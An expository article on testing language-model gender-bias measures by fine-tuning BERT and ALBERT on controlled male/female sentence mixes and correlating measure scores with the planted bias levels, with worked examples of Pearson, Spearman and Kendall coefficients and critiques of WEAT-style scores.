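# Rank correlation as a test of bias measures: assumptions, strengths and pitfalls

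## What a bias measure is and why it needs a test

A bias measure is a procedure that gives a language model a number intended to express how biased the model is. *Metrics for What, Metrics for Whom* (Delobelle, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 146 papers proposing such measures. Deciding which measures work is hard because nobody knows the true bias of an ordinary model. One way around this is to make several versions of a model, each with a chosen amount of bias, score every version with the measure, and compute the correlation between the scores and the chosen amounts.

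A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to words in context. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual two stages of training. Pre-training exposes the model to a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, selected set, which shifts the model's probabilities towards that set. The survey uses "social bias" to mean unequal treatment or outcomes between social groups that are rooted in history and power.

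The sentences "She is a nurse" and "He is a nurse" differ in one word and are equally grammatical. A model that has learned the stereotype from its training text will tend to give the "she" version the higher probability. But one pair is weak evidence of bias, because "he" and "she" also differ in how often they occur, and a model can favour one of them for that reason alone. A bias measure therefore needs many sentences and a rule for separating the effect of a stereotype from that of word frequency.

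### Five measures built on word probabilities

In *Comparing Intrinsic Gender Bias Evaluation Measures without using Human Annotated Examples*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023) proposed the correlation test and tried it on five measures. All five work with masked language models such as Google's BERT, which learn by filling in blanked-out words.

The oldest is the template score of Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*. The researcher blanks the subject of "He is a programmer" and reads off the probability that BERT gives to "he" in the gap. BERT may favour "he" at the start of a sentence whatever the job, so the researcher then blanks the job too and reads off the probability again. The ratio of these probabilities shows how much the word "programmer" raised the chance of "he". Doing the same for "she" and subtracting gives the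 score:

score = log [P(he, job shown) / P(he, job hidden)] − log [P(she, job shown) / P(she, job hidden)]

Suppose that showing the job raises the probability of "he" from 0.50 to 0.60 and lowers that of "she" from 0.25 to 0.20. The score is log 1.2 − log 0.8, or about 0.41 in natural logarithms, a tilt towards men. A score of 0 means that the job changes both probabilities by the same factor.

*StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) replaced templates with sentences written by crowdworkers. Each item has a context and three ways to complete it. For example, "Girls tend to be more … than boys" can be completed with "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (the anti-stereotype) or "fish" (unrelated). The StereoSet score is the percentage of items in which the stereotype has a higher average log-probability than the anti-stereotype, calculated over the words that differ, given the words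 that the sentences share. The value for no bias is 50, but a model that chooses at random also gets 50, so the unrelated option is used to compute a separate score for language ability.

A model may still give "John" a higher probability than "Shaniqua" in a blank simply because "John" is more common in the training text. *CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) therefore keeps the differing words fixed and instead blanks out the shared words one at a time, then adds up their log-probabilities. For the nurse pair, it compares how likely "is a nurse" is after "she" and after "he". The final score is again the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotyped sentence gets the higher total, with 50 as the ideal.

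Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Unmasking the Mask*, objected to hiding words at all, because it removes information and BERT often fails to predict the hidden word. They report 63% accuracy for the words that the CrowS-Pairs score hides and 2% for those that the StereoSet score hides. Their all-unmasked-likelihood score, AUL, gives the model the complete sentence, has it predict every word, and averages the log-probabilities. AULA does the same but multiplies each word's log-probability by its average attention weight, which reflects how heavily the model draws on that word. Both produce the same kind of percentage, where 50 means no bias.

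Accuracy under AUL rises to 83% on CrowS-Pairs and 92% on StereoSet. This is weak support for AUL as a bias measure, since the model is given the words it has to predict. When Kaneko and Bollegala shuffled the CrowS-Pairs sentences into random order, BERT still reproduced 70% of the words.

| Measure | What the model predicts | What it is given | Range | No bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template score | "he" and "she" | "… is a programmer", then the same with the job hidden | no limits | 0 |
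| StereoSet score | the differing words ("she", "he") | the shared words ("is a nurse") | 0 to 100 | 50 |
| CrowS-Pairs score | the shared words, one at a time | the rest of the sentence | 0 to 100 | 50 |
| AUL | every word | the whole sentence | 0 to 100 | 50 |
| AULA | every word, with attention weights | the whole sentence | 0 to 100 | 50 |

The four percentages count how often a model gives the stereotyped sentence more probability and ignore how much more. A model that gives every stereotyped sentence slightly more probability scores 100, as does a model that gives each one a thousand times more.

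These measures are all intrinsic, meaning that they are computed from a model's internal representations or its word probabilities. An extrinsic measure is based on behaviour on a task, such as whether a system links "she" to the secretary and "he" to the physician when the sentence is ambiguous. Extrinsic measures are closer to actual use, but they usually require fine-tuning for the task, and Nadeem and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to separate bias in the task's training data from bias in the original model.

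The intrinsic measures are several years old but still current, and *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) calls StereoSet foundational. Applying them to newer models takes some care because most chat systems predict the next word from the words before it, while the CrowS-Pairs score needs context on both sides of the blank. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) lists CrowS-Pairs as usable with next-word models through ordinary log-probabilities. But Nangia and colleagues knew of no tractable way to estimate their original score for such models, so the two scores may not measure the same thing.

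### No standard to check against

The choice of measure can change whether a model appears biased. On StereoSet's 255 gender pairs, Kaneko and Bollegala found that BERT scored 63.1 by the StereoSet rule, 49.8 by AUL and 48.6 by AULA, so the same model on the same sentences looks either clearly stereotyped or about neutral. On the CrowS-Pairs items about socioeconomic status, the CrowS-Pairs score was 58.7 and AUL was 41.9, on opposite sides of the no-bias score of 50. A reader cannot tell from these scores alone which measure to believe.

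Psychologists call intelligence a construct, meaning something that they cannot observe directly and must infer from imperfect signs. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) treats model bias as a construct too. Construct validity is the degree to which differences in scores correspond to differences in the construct. It is separate from reliability, the precision of the instrument, because a measure can give very stable scores while measuring the wrong thing.

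Several kinds of evidence can support a measure's validity. The most direct is agreement with a known standard, often called criterion validity, such as when someone checks a cheap thermometer against a laboratory one. Van der Wal and colleagues note that bias has no gold standard.

A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same construct. Existing bias measures do poorly on this. *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues, 2023) cites work in which benchmarks for supposedly the same bias gave conflicting results. Even measures that agree can be wrong, because two measures built in the same way can share the same error. A measure also needs discriminant validity, which means it must stay distinct from measures of other concepts, such as how well the model handles language. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies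 both ideas to fifty-six AI benchmarks.

Another test of a bias measure is whether it agrees with later outcomes, which Jacobs and Wallach (2019) call predictive validity in *Measurement and Fairness*. Kurita and colleagues tried this early on. They built a system on BERT that decides whom a pronoun refers to, and compared the template-based bias of each text's topic with the system's tendency to link a female pronoun to nobody in the text. They call the two "highly correlated", though the Spearman coefficient, which compares rank orders on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.207. The correlation is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 4 × 10⁻¹¹), but it is weak.

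A more basic problem is that researchers often don't specify what an unbiased model would do. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues discuss a test that asks a model to fill in the country in a sentence about where pirates come from. An unbiased model might give every country the same probability, but then it would have to ignore that Austria has no coast. Of the 90 bias tests they examined, 22% did not make clear how a model would ideally behave. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined four benchmarks, including StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, and found that such benchmarks often lack a clear statement of what they measure.

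### Human labels as the earlier check

Before the correlation test, Kaneko and Bollegala tested bias measures against human judgments. Six annotators had judged each CrowS-Pairs item. The researchers put items with more than three "biased" votes in one group and the rest in another, then tested how well each measure's score for an item predicted its group. They reported this as the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly drawn "biased" item gets a higher score than a randomly drawn item from the other group. Guessing gives 0.5. For BERT, the AUCs that Kaneko and colleagues later tabulated range from 0.45 for the StereoSet score to 0.71 for AULA.

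The 2023 paper's introduction describes this earlier check as a rank correlation, but the 2021 paper rejected Pearson and Spearman coefficients for it because the human labels were yes-or-no and the scores were continuous.

Labels of this kind are expensive. Nangia and colleagues paid workers in the United States at least $15 an hour to write 2,000 pairs, collected five more judgements on each, and discarded 490 pairs at that stage. Another language or culture would need new pairs and new labels, since stereotypes differ. Human judgement is also an inconsistent standard. When the same team had new annotators check samples from both datasets, 80% of the CrowS-Pairs items passed, but only 62% of the StereoSet items did. The method also cannot be used on the template score, because templates have no human labels.

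A more basic problem is that annotators judge sentences, whereas a bias measure is supposed to assess models. If a model had no bias, a perfect measure would find no preference in any pair, and its AUC would be near 0.5. A high AUC therefore depends on the model being biased as well as on the measure being good. It cannot show whether the measure would distinguish a mildly biased model from a severely biased one, which is mostly what people want a bias measure for.

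### The correlation test in four steps

The correlation test compares models directly and doesn't need labels for the standard it checks measures against, though four of the five measures still need human-written pairs to produce their scores.

1. Set the levels. The researcher chooses several bias levels *b* between 0 and 1 and assembles a training set for each, so that *b* is, for instance, the share of sentences about men in a mix of sentences about men and women.
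2. Train the models. The researcher fine-tunes a fresh copy of one pre-trained model on each set, which yields a series of bias-controlled models.
3. Score them. The bias measure under test gives each model a number.
4. Correlate. The researcher computes a Pearson or Spearman coefficient between the scores and the levels, and reads a high value as a point in the measure's favour.

In validity terms, the training mix serves as a known standard that researchers create themselves. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest much the same check, testing whether a measure gives higher scores to models that researchers designed to be more biased. However, they expect more from separate studies of convergent validity, discriminant validity and content validity, which is whether a measure covers all the relevant parts of the construct.

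The test rests on these assumptions:

- Changing the training mix changes the model's bias by the intended amount and in the intended direction.
- The planted bias is the kind of bias that the measure claims to detect.
- The score is monotonic in the bias level, so that a higher level never gives a lower score.
- Fine-tuning on different mixes leaves the model's general quality about equal, or else the score does not respond to general quality.
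- Non-biased errors, meaning wrong answers that do not follow the stereotype, do not push the score up.
- The series contains enough models, and the results are independent enough, for the coefficient to be stable.
- A measure that ranks planted bias correctly will also rank the bias that models pick up in ordinary training.

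## Planting gender bias at eleven levels: the 2023 test

Kaneko and colleagues carried out the four steps for gender bias in English. They trained BERT and ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, on text in which the share of male sentences ranged from none to all, and computed how closely each of the five bias measures followed that share. None followed it closely, with coefficients ranging from 0.09 to 0.60, even though a simple check showed that the models had changed a great deal.

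### Mixing male and female sentences

The researchers started from two word lists. The female list has ten words: she, woman, female, her, wife, mother, girl, sister, daughter and girlfriend. The male list has eleven, because "him" and "his" both correspond to "her": he, man, male, him, his, husband, father, boy, brother, son and boyfriend. They searched unlabelled text for sentences with at least one listed word, and dropped every sentence with words from both lists. They would keep "The nurse missed her train" as a female sentence but drop "The nurse missed her husband", because "husband" is on the male list.

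The sorting does not depend on stereotypes, so "He is a nurse" and "He is an engineer" are both male sentences, and a training set can contain either.

The sentences came from two sources, a 2021 collection of news text and BookCorpus, a collection of books. From each source the researchers sampled 2 million male and 2 million female sentences for training, and they set aside another 100,000 sentences as development data. If N is 2 million, the training set for bias level *b* contains

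*b*N male sentences and (1 − *b*)N female sentences.

At *b* = 0.3, for example, that is 600,000 male and 1.4 million female sentences. Every set has N sentences in total, so all the models train on the same amount of text. (The sentence in the paper that states this rule swaps the male and female sets, but the formula next to it and the end cases make the intended direction clear.)

At level 0 all the sentences are female, at level 1 they are all male, and at 0.5 the mix is balanced, so a level of 0 does not mean "no bias". A good measure should give a score that leans female at level 0 and male at level 1.

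The researchers used eleven levels, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. At each level they trained a fresh copy of the model on its original fill-in-the-blank task with default settings. With two models and two text sources, this produced 44 bias-controlled models. Each coefficient in the results is calculated from eleven of them.

### Checking that the models changed

A correlation with *b* means little if the extra training didn't change the models' bias. To check that it had, Kaneko and colleagues blanked out the first word of sentences such as "He is a writer" and measured the probabilities the models gave to "he" and "she". They averaged these probabilities over occupations without a strong gender stereotype, such as writer and musician.

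Before the extra training, both models favoured "he". BERT gave "he" a probability of 0.48 and "she" 0.28, and ALBERT gave them 0.64 and 0.22. After training on the news mixes, the probability of "he" rose with *b* and that of "she" fell, and at *b* = 0.5 both were close to one half. Below *b* = 0.2, the probability of "she" was higher than the share of female sentences, and above 0.8, the probability of "he" was higher than the share of male sentences. The researchers conclude that finer steps near the ends of the range might be hard to control. The models' behaviour therefore does not change evenly with *b*.

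They also looked at one sentence from CrowS-Pairs, about someone who "doesn't have time for the family due to work obligations", with the subject blanked. Kaneko and colleagues list BERT's five most probable words for the gap at several levels:

| Model | Five most probable words, in order |
|---|---|
| Original BERT | he, she, mom, dad, it |
| *b* = 0 | she, mum, mother, kim, woman |
| *b* = 0.3 | she, he, and, but, it |
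| *b* = 0.5 | she, he, it, and, wife |
| *b* = 0.7 | he, she, mum, and, it |
| *b* = 1 | he, and, dad, also, but |

The gendered words move as intended. However, "and", "but" and "also" are odd subjects for a sentence, and none is in the original model's list. The extra training may have changed more than the model's gender bias, though a single sentence is weak evidence for that.

The check is convincing only for the overall balance between "he" and "she" in models trained on news. The paper has no matching plot for the models trained on books. Because the occupations were neutral by design, the averages cannot show whether the models became more likely to link men with engineering or women with nursing.

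### The correlations

The first four rows of the table give the coefficient for each measure. The last two rows give the AUCs from the earlier check against human labels.

| Model and standard | Template score | StereoSet score | CrowS-Pairs score | AUL | AULA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, news | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| BERT, books | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| ALBERT, news | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
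| ALBERT, books | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| BERT, human AUC | – | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| ALBERT, human AUC | – | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

Kaneko and colleagues call these coefficients "Pearson's rank correlation", but Pearson's coefficient uses the values themselves, while a rank correlation, such as Spearman's, uses only their order. The bias levels are evenly spaced, so replacing them with their ranks would not change the result. Replacing the scores with their ranks could change it, and the paper does not make clear whether the researchers did so.

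All twenty coefficients are positive, but they are low for a test in which the researchers controlled the bias. Each is computed from eleven models, so chance could account for most of them. The coefficients also depend heavily on the model and the text. AULA's ranges from 0.34 to 0.60, while AULA and AUL differ by only 0.02 to 0.06 for any one model and text. News gave a higher coefficient than books in nine of the ten comparisons and tied in the other. The book mixes may have shifted the models less, but without a manipulation check for them this is a guess.

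The researchers' main result from the table is that, for BERT, the four measures that can be checked against human labels rank in the same order on news, on books and in the human check: AULA, AUL, the CrowS-Pairs score and the StereoSet score. For ALBERT, the top two also agree, but the StereoSet score ranks above the CrowS-Pairs score in the human check, below it after training on news, and level with it at 0.22 after training on books.

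AUC and correlation have different scales, so only the order they give can be compared. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a correlation of 0. On BERT, the StereoSet score has an AUC of 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, but a weakly positive correlation of 0.22.

The agreement on order gives the new test modest support. Four measures can be ranked in 24 different orders, so a full match would be unlikely if the two checks were unrelated. However, the researchers used sentences from CrowS-Pairs for both. In other ways the checks are less alike than the table suggests. Kaneko and Bollegala had reported the AUCs for a version of BERT that distinguishes capital letters, while the 2023 test used one that does not. Those AUCs also cover all nine kinds of bias in CrowS-Pairs, not just gender, which makes up 262 of the 1,508 pairs. Kaneko and Bollegala also designed AUL and AULA, the measures that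 came top in both checks.

Kaneko and colleagues warn that a measure that correlates highly in their test may still not evaluate a model's bias sufficiently, and they advise against choosing a measure "purely based on correlation coefficients" from this method. They also acknowledge that they tested only English models and only gender bias.

### What planting bias gains

The design still has advantages over its alternatives, chiefly that the experimenter changes the bias. Two released models differ in size, training text and much else, and any of those differences could explain why one gets a higher bias score. The models in this series have the same starting point, amount of text and training settings, so if the scores change systematically with *b*, the mix caused the change. Kaneko and colleagues trained only one model per level, though, so a difference between two neighbouring levels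 could be due to chance in training.

The standard also takes little human labour, since twenty-one words and a large body of text replace six annotators per sentence pair. A researcher working on a new language would need new lists and new text, but no new judgements about which sentences express a stereotype. The lists will not always translate neatly because some languages, such as Finnish, have a single pronoun for "he" and "she".

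The correlation test also makes it possible to compare measures that use different test sentences. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, found that bias measures and datasets are often coupled, which makes it hard to draw reliable conclusions from either. If one measure gives a higher score on its own dataset than another measure gives on a different dataset, the cause may be the formula or the sentences. The correlation test avoids this problem by comparing how both measures rank the same models. In the 2023 study, this mattered only for the template score, which the human check could not cover.

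Kaneko and colleagues point out that their method works with any way of planting bias, so researchers can also use other definitions of bias. *Evaluating Gender Bias of Pre-trained Language Models in Natural Language Inference* (2023) extends the method to a reasoning task by defining the bias level as the share of stereotyped answers among the wrong answers in the training data.

A parallel project shows that bias can be planted for more than two groups. In *So Can We Use Intrinsic Bias Measures or Not?*, Schröder, Schulz and colleagues linked 100 occupations at random to two genders, five ethnic groups and four religions. Most cooks might be Hindu in one training set and Muslim in another. They wrote these links into template sentences and trained BERT on them. Because the links were random, a model could not reproduce them from stereotypes learned in pre-training.

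As a manipulation check, the researchers correlated the model's probabilities for each group with the proportions in the training data. If the coefficient fell below 0.85, they trained again, up to five times, and kept the best model. The measures did much better on gender than on the other attributes, so a measure that works for gender may fail for others. Direct Bias, for example, compares the direction of a word's vector (the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model) with a direction that separates the groups. Its correlation with the planted bias of individual occupations was 0.35 for gender, 0.17 for ethnicity and −0.10 for religion.

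### What the mix controls

The 2023 mix changes how often gendered words occur, which is not the same as changing a stereotype. *Stereotype and Skew* (de Vassimon Manela, Errington and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of gender bias. Skew is a general tilt towards one gender, whatever the occupation. Stereotype is the tendency to assign men and women the occupations that people associate with their gender.

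They measured skew and stereotype with WinoBias, a set of sentences about people in various occupations. In half of the sentences a pronoun fits the stereotype, and in the other half it goes against it. The model has to fill in the pronoun. For each pronoun in each half, they computed an F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong uses of a pronoun and missed ones. Skew is the gap between the F1 scores for "he" and "she" within a half, averaged over the halves. Stereotype is the gap between the halves for one pronoun, averaged over the pronouns.

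If "he" is the expected answer in half the sentences of each set, a model that always answers "he" has an F1 of 0.67 for "he" and 0 for "she" in both sets. Its skew is therefore 0.67 and its stereotype is 0. This model is plainly biased, but it gives the same answer for nurses and engineers. The bias-controlled models near *b* = 1 resemble it.

A short calculation shows why the mix should mostly plant skew. For any occupation, the odds that a sentence mentioning it is male are

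male odds = *b* / (1 − *b*) × (how often male sentences mention the job) / (how often female sentences mention it).

The researchers sampled at random from fixed pools of male and female sentences, so the second fraction stays about the same at every level. Only the first fraction changes, and it is the same for every occupation. Suppose "nurse" occurs in 1 of every 10,000 male sentences and 9 of every 10,000 female ones, and "engineer" in 6 and 2.

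| *b* | Male share of "nurse" sentences | Male share of "engineer" sentences | Engineer odds divided by nurse odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 25% | 27 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 75% | 27 |
| 0.9 | 50% | 96% | 27 |

Both occupations become more male as *b* rises, but the gap between them stays the same on the odds scale. A model that learned these proportions exactly would become more skewed towards men but no more stereotyped. Real models learn them less exactly, and a percentage score also depends on the test pairs, because a tilt towards "he" favours the stereotype in a sentence about an engineer and works against it in one about a nurse.

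This casts doubt on Kaneko and colleagues' inference, from the template score's low correlations, that the score does not accurately measure gender bias. Kurita and colleagues built the score to divide out the model's prior preference for "he" or "she". If the mix multiplies the odds of "he" by the same factor whether or not the job is visible, the factor cancels and the score does not change. A sound measure of stereotype should then produce a correlation near zero. De Vassimon Manela and colleagues tried much the same division to reduce bias, and found that it removed skew but increased stereotype. The template score may have other faults, but this test is poorly suited to finding them.

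Changing pronoun frequencies can shift stereotype scores. *Pythia* (2023) introduced a family of language models with fully documented training data and repeated parts of their pre-training with the gender of pronouns swapped. The largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, went from favouring stereotyped sentences to favouring anti-stereotyped ones. *Rewriting History* (2025) similarly reports that swapping pronouns in documents that mention stereotyped professions reduced the gap in accuracy between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences.

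Swapping "he is an engineer" to "she is an engineer" changes the pairing of gender and job as well as the number of male and female pronouns. The 2023 mix uses whole sentences and leaves each pairing intact. The swapping experiments therefore show that training data can change stereotypes, but not that mixing unaltered sentences does.

An earlier experiment varied the two kinds of bias separately. In *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021) drew each occupation's probability of appearing with a male pronoun from a bell curve. They set the centre of the curve at eleven values from 0.25 to 0.75. Moving the centre makes occupations more male or more female on average, which is skew. Widening the curve pushes occupations further apart, which is closer to stereotype. They used six widths and trained BERT five times for each combination of centre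 and width, which gave them 330 versions of the model.

They then compared several measures based on word vectors with the bias that the trained models showed when filling in pronouns. The best known of these measures is WEAT, which tests whether one group of occupations lies closer to male words and another closer to female words. WEAT tracked the spread between occupations but not the average tilt. The only score significantly related to the tilt was one the researchers had built specifically for skew, and the relationship was weak, at 0.21. If they had varied only the tilt, as the 2023 mix does, WEAT would have appeared to fail.

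## What Pearson, Spearman and Kendall coefficients detect and ignore

Pearson's coefficient measures how close the points lie to a straight line when the scores are plotted against the bias levels. Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients depend only on the order of the scores. None of the three depends on the overall spread of the scores or on the score an unbiased model gets, so a measure can reach a correlation of 1 and still be useless for many purposes.

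### The formulas

Suppose that a researcher has *n* bias-controlled models. Model *i* has the bias level bᵢ and the score sᵢ, and b̄ and s̄ are the averages over all the models. Pearson's coefficient is

r = Σ(bᵢ − b̄)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(bᵢ − b̄)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

where Σ means adding up over the models. A model adds to the top line if its level and score are both above average or both below. The bottom line scales the result to lie between −1 and 1. It is 1 only if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line.

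Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's coefficient applied to ranks. The researcher replaces the lowest score with 1, the next with 2 and so on, does the same for the levels, and puts the ranks into the formula above. If all the scores and all the levels are different, the formula simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

where dᵢ is the difference between model *i*'s two ranks.

Kendall's coefficient is based on pairs of models. A pair is concordant if the model with the higher level also has the higher score, and discordant if it has the lower score. With C concordant and D discordant pairs and no ties, the coefficient is

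τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2]

The denominator is the total number of pairs, so τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. At τ = 0.8, for example, 90% of the pairs are in the right order.

When models have equal scores, Spearman's coefficient assigns each the average of the ranks they would have filled, and the researcher must then use the full Pearson formula. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) states that the short formula holds only without ties, but *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024), which deals with tests of measures for generated text, gives only the short one. The difference is usually small, but if a measure gives every model the same score, the short formula returns 0.5, however many models there are. The full formula gives 0/0, which correctly leaves the coefficient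 undefined.

For Kendall's coefficient, the usual correction, as in *An Approach to Study the Structural Consistency of Triangle Badness Functions* (2026), is

τ_b = (C − D) / √[(C + D + T_b)(C + D + T_s)]

where T_b counts the pairs that tie only on the level and T_s those that tie only on the score. Without the correction, τ cannot exceed 1 minus the share of tied pairs, as *Swap distance minimization in SOV languages* (2023) proves.

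Scores can tie because the percentage measures have a limited number of possible values. Levels tie when a researcher trains several models at each level, which is otherwise good practice. For example, with six levels and two models at each, a measure might order all the models correctly across levels but give the two models at each level slightly different scores. Six of the 66 pairs of models then tie on level. The uncorrected τ is 0.91, τ_b is 0.95 and Spearman's coefficient is 0.99, all below 1 even though the measure orders the levels correctly.

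### A worked example

For example, six models might have levels of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, where 0 means no planted bias. (In the 2023 test, the balanced mix was at 0.5 instead.) A measure might give the six models scores of 0.10, 0.11, 0.13, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.95.

The average level is 0.5 and the average score is 0.323. The numerator of Pearson's formula is 0.534, and the sums of squared deviations are 0.700 for the levels and 0.557 for the scores. So r = 0.534 / √(0.700 × 0.557), or about 0.86. Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients are both 1 because the scores are in the same order as the levels.

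Swapping the third and fourth scores changes the ranks to 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, 6. Two models are each one rank out of place, so Σdᵢ² is 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/210 = 0.943. One of the 15 pairs is discordant, so τ = (14 − 1)/15 = 0.867. The table lists other changes to the original scores.

| Scores | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall (τ_b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.86 | 1 | 1 |
| Third and fourth swapped (0.13 and 0.20) | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
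| Fifth and sixth swapped (0.45 and 0.95) | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| First three all 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Logarithms of the original scores | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |

The rank coefficients are the same for both swaps, although the scores are 0.07 apart in one and 0.50 apart in the other. Spearman's coefficient is also nearly the same for a measure that swaps two adjacent models and one that gives the three least biased models the same score. The second fault is much worse for someone who wants to detect mild bias.

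Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ differ mainly in how much a model that is far out of place lowers them. For six models ordered from least to most biased, the score ranks 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5 and 4, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 both contain three discordant pairs, so τ is 0.6 for each. Spearman's ρ is 0.83 for the first ranking and 0.66 for the second, where the unbiased model scores higher than three biased ones. Because τ is usually closer to 0 than ρ on the same data, a Kendall coefficient from one study is not comparable with a Spearman coefficient from another.

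### Changes that leave a coefficient the same

Suppose that someone multiplies every score by a positive number *a* and adds a constant *c*. The average score changes in the same way, so *c* drops out of every difference sᵢ − s̄, and each difference is *a* times as large. The factor *a* then appears once above and once below the line in Pearson's formula and cancels. Pearson's coefficient is therefore the same for any rescaled or shifted version of a measure. (A negative *a* only reverses the sign.)

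Strictly increasing transformations, such as a logarithm or, for positive scores, a square, do not change rank coefficients because they preserve the order of the scores. They can change Pearson's coefficient. Taking logarithms of the scores in the example raises it from 0.86 to 0.95, although the new scores contain the same information. The template score is a difference of logarithms but could equally have been left as a ratio, which would change its Pearson coefficient but not its Spearman coefficient.

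A good reason to prefer a rank coefficient here is that the bias level is a share of the training data, and equal steps in that share may not produce equal steps in the model's bias, as they did not in the 2023 manipulation check. A Pearson coefficient below 1 may therefore be due to the scale of the levels, even if nothing is wrong with the measure.

However, a rank coefficient does not show where the score is nearly flat. In the example, the score rises by only 0.03 as the level goes from 0 to 0.4, and by 0.75 as it goes from 0.6 to 1. A small amount of noise would scramble the order of the first three models. Pearson and rank coefficients also both assume that the score should keep moving in one direction, which is wrong for some unsigned scores.

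Two invented measures show how much can be wrong behind a coefficient of 1.

- A narrow measure gives the six models 0.500, 0.502, 0.504, 0.506, 0.508 and 0.510. All three coefficients are 1, but the most biased model scores only 0.01 more than the unbiased one. If the score were the share of the 262 gender pairs in CrowS-Pairs on which a model favours the stereotype, there would be only three possible values in that range, so six models could not even get six different scores.
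- A false-alarm measure gives them 0.40, 0.52, 0.64, 0.76, 0.88 and 1.00, on a scale where 0 is meant to indicate no bias. All three coefficients are again 1, but the unbiased model appears substantially biased.

A researcher who reports a high coefficient therefore still has several properties to test:

- Zero point: whether several models without planted bias score close to the stated no-bias value.
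- Range: whether the gap between the least and most biased models is large compared with the differences between models retrained at the same level.
- Spacing: whether the score responds over the whole range of levels, which a plot shows better than any coefficient.
- Comparability: whether the same score indicates the same amount of bias in different base models.

### Comparable extremes and a trustworthy zero

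*Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) formally defines comparability and the zero point for measures that use word vectors. These measures rely on cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A word such as "nurse" counts as unbiased if it is equally similar, on average, to a set of male words and a matching set of female words.

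Their first requirement is that a score's highest and lowest possible values do not depend on the vectors of the group words ("he", "she" and so on). Models give these words different vectors, so without this condition the same score could be extreme for one model and moderate for another. The second requirement is that a score takes its no-bias value if, and only if, every test word is equally similar to every group, so biases that cancel out on average must not produce that value.

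WEAT consists of two scores, and each fails one of the requirements. The first is a single word's association, which is its average similarity to the male words minus its average similarity to the female words. The second is the effect size, which compares two sets of test words, such as typically male and typically female occupations. It is the difference between the two sets' average associations, divided by the standard deviation of the associations of all the test words.

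| Score | Comparable extremes | Trustworthy zero |
|---|---|---|
| WEAT, single word | no | yes |
| WEAT, effect size | yes | no |
| Direct Bias | yes | no |

The single-word score isn't comparable across models. Schröder and colleagues prove that its maximum is the distance between the average male vector and the average female vector, after scaling each group word's vector to length 1. They report a distance of 0.198 for DistilRoBERTa and 1.123 for the large version of BERT, so a score of 0.15 would be close to the maximum in the first model and small in the second. But they also report 5.206 for XLNet, which is impossible because two averages of vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart. The other distances may therefore also be wrong, although the proof doesn't depend on them.

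The effect size can be 0 even when every word leans the same way. Suppose two typically male occupations have associations of 0.2 and 0.1, and two typically female occupations also have 0.2 and 0.1. All four words lean male, but the two sets have the same average, so the effect size is 0.

Comparable extremes are not enough either. The effect size always lies between −2 and 2. If the two male occupations each have an association of 0.01 and the two female ones each have −0.01, it is 2, the maximum. If the male occupations have 0.30 and 0.10 and the female ones −0.10 and −0.30, it is only 1.79, although the gap between the averages is twenty times as large. Because the gap is divided by the standard deviation, the effect size increases when associations within each set are more uniform. Schröder and colleagues observed this in DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, where a selection of job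 titles that separated more clearly by gender had the lower effect size.

Schröder and colleagues give a less convincing example in their earlier paper. They report that replacing "bishop" and "sociologist" with the more stereotyped "lawmaker" and "nurse" reduced the effect size from 1.73 to almost exactly 0. This is impossible under the formula, because more stereotyped words move the averages of the two sets further apart, so the effect size has to stay well above 0.

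Direct Bias requires a gender direction among the word vectors. The usual method takes the direction along which pairs such as "man" and "woman" vary most, but they may vary most in something other than gender. A maximally biased word can then score 0. With 25 such pairs in BERT, the direction mostly reflected just two of them.

The earlier paper also shows directly that correlation can miss a lack of comparability. Schröder and colleagues proposed a measure, SAME, whose score for a single word (with two groups) is WEAT's single-word score divided by its maximum. Within one model that maximum is constant, so the two scores have identical correlations with the planted bias of individual occupations, even though only SAME has comparable extremes. A correlation across different models could reveal some of the difference, because the maximum can change between models. Across five models trained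 on the same planted bias, the spread of the word scores varied somewhat more for WEAT (a relative difference of 0.150) than for SAME (0.121).

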